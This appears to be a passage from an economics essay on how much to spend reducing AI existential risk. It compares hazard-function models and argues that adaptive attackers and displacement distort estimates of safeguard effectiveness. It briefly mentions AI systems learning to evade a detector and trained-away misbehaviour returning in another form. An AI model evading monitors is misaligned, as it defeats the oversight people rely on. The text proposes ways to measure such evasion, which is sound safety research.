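An attacker's response makes it even riskier to extrapolate from one measurement. These are the elasticities in the earlier example of an attacker who chooses how hard to try, if his effort stays at 9 and if he adjusts it:

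| Defence d | Elasticity with effort fixed | Elasticity when effort responds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 4.5 |

An analyst who correctly measured 0.13 at d = 4 would badly underestimate the return at d = 81, where the attacker is close to giving up.

No choice of φ and ξ can fix this, because in Jones's formula an extra unit of spending never removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the unit before it. When the attacker adjusts its effort in response to defence, that percentage can rise. One more unit of defence removes about 3 percent of the remaining risk at d = 4, 2 percent at d = 25 and nearly 6 percent at d = 81.

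Jones concludes that society should spend nothing if the first dollar isn't worth its cost. This is correct in his formula, where no later dollar achieves more than the first, but displacement can make the first dollars the least useful. The Dutch estimates imply that total car thefts would not have fallen until about 45 percent of cars had immobilisers. A government that judged immobilisers by total thefts when only a few cars had them would have abandoned a good policy.

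### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. For years, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists thought a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers expected prices to rise faster, they asked for higher wages, and many countries ended up with high inflation and high unemployment together. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the general point, now called the Lucas critique, that a relation estimated under one policy can change when the policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy.

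In the table of elasticities, for example, an attacker's effort of 9 is his best response to a defence of 1, so a forecast that keeps his effort at 9 when the defence changes ignores his response to the change. Forecasts based on accident data can have the same fault when drivers respond to better brakes by driving differently.

Lucas's remedy was to estimate things that stay the same when policy changes. For a fatigue crack, these are the constants that relate load to crack growth. For an attacker, they are what he wants, what he gives up to make an effort, and how effort improves his chances. An analyst who knew all three in the effort example could predict the result of any defence without data on past attacks. For real terrorists or people who misuse AI, she would have to infer them, often from the same sparse record of attacks.

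Deterrence makes that record harder to interpret. Suppose 100 people a year would attack an unprotected system. Safeguards deter 90 of them and stop five of the ten who try. The defender records ten attempts and five successes, so the safeguards appear to stop half of all attacks when they actually prevented 95 percent. If only ten people had ever wanted to attack, and the safeguards deterred nobody and stopped five, the records would be identical. The records alone therefore can't be used to tell how much harm the spending on safeguards prevented.

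Accident prevention usually leaves better evidence than deterring attacks does. An inspector who finds a crack records it, and engineers can estimate how long the part would have lasted. An attack that someone decided against goes unrecorded unless an investigator later uncovers the plan, as the 9/11 Commission did when it learned that al-Qaeda had considered attacking a nuclear plant.

### Asteroids and other replies to Jones

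Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, compares AI with asteroids. Both could cause extinction, and a country that reduces either risk also protects countries that pay nothing. She puts the chance that an asteroid devastates the United States at about 2.4 in a million per year. In 2022 NASA deliberately hit a harmless asteroid with a spacecraft and changed its path. Chevalier guesses that such work has halved the risk, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. Over ten years, the calculation is

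2.4 in a million × ½ × 10 years × 340 million people = about 4,100 expected lives.

That is roughly $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. The halving is a guess, and nobody knows whether the government would have paid more if it had needed to. Still, Chevalier seems right to conclude that governments spend much less on extinction risks than standard values of life imply.

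Her comparison helps predict what governments will pay, but it is a poor guide to what their spending achieves against an opponent. Asteroids don't adapt to NASA's tests, so one successful deflection test is good evidence about the next similar asteroid. Chevalier expects that deflection may eventually be almost certain to work on asteroids found years in advance, which would put φ near 1 for them. A successful test of an AI safeguard is weaker evidence, because attackers can look for ways around the safeguard.

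Chevalier describes how other governments might adapt, though she doesn't discuss attackers who adapt. If the United States limited its AI development to reduce the risk, other countries might take more risks to gain an economic advantage. This displacement between countries would lower φ even if every American safeguard worked.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the elasticity directly. Before solving the full model, Jones makes a rough calculation in which

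x / (1 − x) = elasticity × δ × 180.

Jones thinks it plausible that one percent more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01 percent, which gives an optimum of about 1.8 percent of GDP. Lashkari (2023) puts two question marks over that 0.01 in the slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, whose 2023 date is evidently a mistake. If one percent more spending cut the risk by 0.5 percent, the same formula would give 47 percent of GDP, so the answer depends heavily on a number for which Jones offers no evidence.

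Lashkari also asks whether society should plan for the worst probabilities it can't rule out, instead of averaging over them. In Jones's model, this can lead to spending nothing. If φ might be zero, then in the worst case safety spending has no effect, so the plan with the best worst-case outcome is to keep the money. Planning for the worst case supports safety spending only if someone can show that it reduces risk by at least a certain amount.

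### Other hazard functions

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a different formula for the yearly chance of catastrophe:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × c^β.

Here A is the level of technology, δ̄ is a constant, and c is the share of potential consumption that people don't give up for safety. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner write x for c, and their α is unrelated to Jones's.) α is positive because they assume better technology is more dangerous. β is greater than 1, so each further sacrifice for safety reduces the risk by less. In their illustration, α is 1 and β is 2.

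This is how much of the original risk remains under each formula, using Jones's baseline and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration:

| Share given up for safety | Jones | Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 98% |
| 10% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 52% | 25% |

Jones's formula and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's give nearly the same results for small budgets but very different results for large ones, because only Jones's includes a minimum level of risk that more spending cannot reduce. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support β > 1 partly with published estimates of how cost-effective it is to reduce existential risks, but they chose β = 2 to make the illustration clear.

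Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula allows for technology that makes attackers more dangerous but has no term for attackers who respond to safety spending. Such a response would lower β, which measures how strongly safety spending reduces risk. Suppose technology doubles and α, which measures how strongly technology raises risk, is 1. If β is 2, society can keep the risk constant by consuming 71 percent of what it could, which is still 41 percent more than before. If attackers' responses cut β to 1, society has to give up half of what it could consume, so it is no richer than before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main conclusion is that growth can make people safer in the long run because richer societies will pay more for safety. This requires β to be greater than α, because otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner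 (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models safety research as a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies the risk by exp(−S). He says nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk, so he fits the model to judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if companies develop AI at full speed and about 40 percent if regulators cap the risk. Gan treats the cap as a year-long pause to do safety research, which implies that a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later risk.

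If adaptation halved the productivity of research and the risk at full speed stayed at 75 percent, the same year would reduce the risk only to about 57 percent. Gan also assumes that knowledge gained from today's models keeps protecting people from later, stronger ones, and shows that his results depend on this. If systems learn to evade a detector, knowing how to build it becomes less valuable. He concludes that a regulator who can't rule out very low productivity can't promise both a tight limit on risk and a short delay, which is similar to the conclusion about planning for the worst case.

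Another difficulty, from Lashkari's slides, is that many safety measures also affect how fast AI develops. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the safety budget before knowing how well the research works, unless that research also makes AI more capable.

### What could narrow the ranges

The most useful evidence about φ would show what misusers do after a safeguard stops them. Companies could introduce a safeguard at different times in different countries and check whether misuse of other models rises, much as van Ours and Vollaard used the staggered arrival of immobilisers. Researchers would also need to track what open-weight models can do.

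To narrow the estimate of ξ, researchers need data that pair spending on safeguards with attackers' effort. The UK AI Security Institute's timings don't include what the safeguards cost, and they come from experts whose job is to keep trying, whereas an attacker can stop. A test closer to the effort example would offer outsiders a fixed prize for defeating a safeguard, let them decide how long to try, and repeat the offer with stronger safeguards. The number who never start would be a rough measure of deterrence. People who want a prize may give up sooner than people who want to cause a disaster, so the results would describe ordinary misusers better than the most dangerous ones.

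For misalignment, developers could use a detector they keep out of training to record whether a kind of misbehaviour they have trained away returns in another form. If it often does, φ is lower than the first results suggest.

None of these measurements is an estimate of extinction risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note that scores on tests of an AI model's abilities are only inputs to a risk estimate, because harm also depends on who the attackers are, which targets they choose and what else they need. They recommend mapping each route from a hazard to the harm and updating the probabilities with incidents and red-team results. If attackers adapt to defences, the update also has to include routes they haven't used yet.

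Measurements at more than one level of protection would help most. The two pairs of φ and ξ both gave an elasticity of 0.1 when society spent 5 percent of GDP. At 20 percent, the elasticity would be about 0.4 if all the risk is removable and 0.05 if only a quarter is. A country is unlikely to spend that much just to measure the elasticity, but a company can quadruple its protection against one kind of misuse, such as phishing, and measure how much phishing remains and how much has moved to other models.
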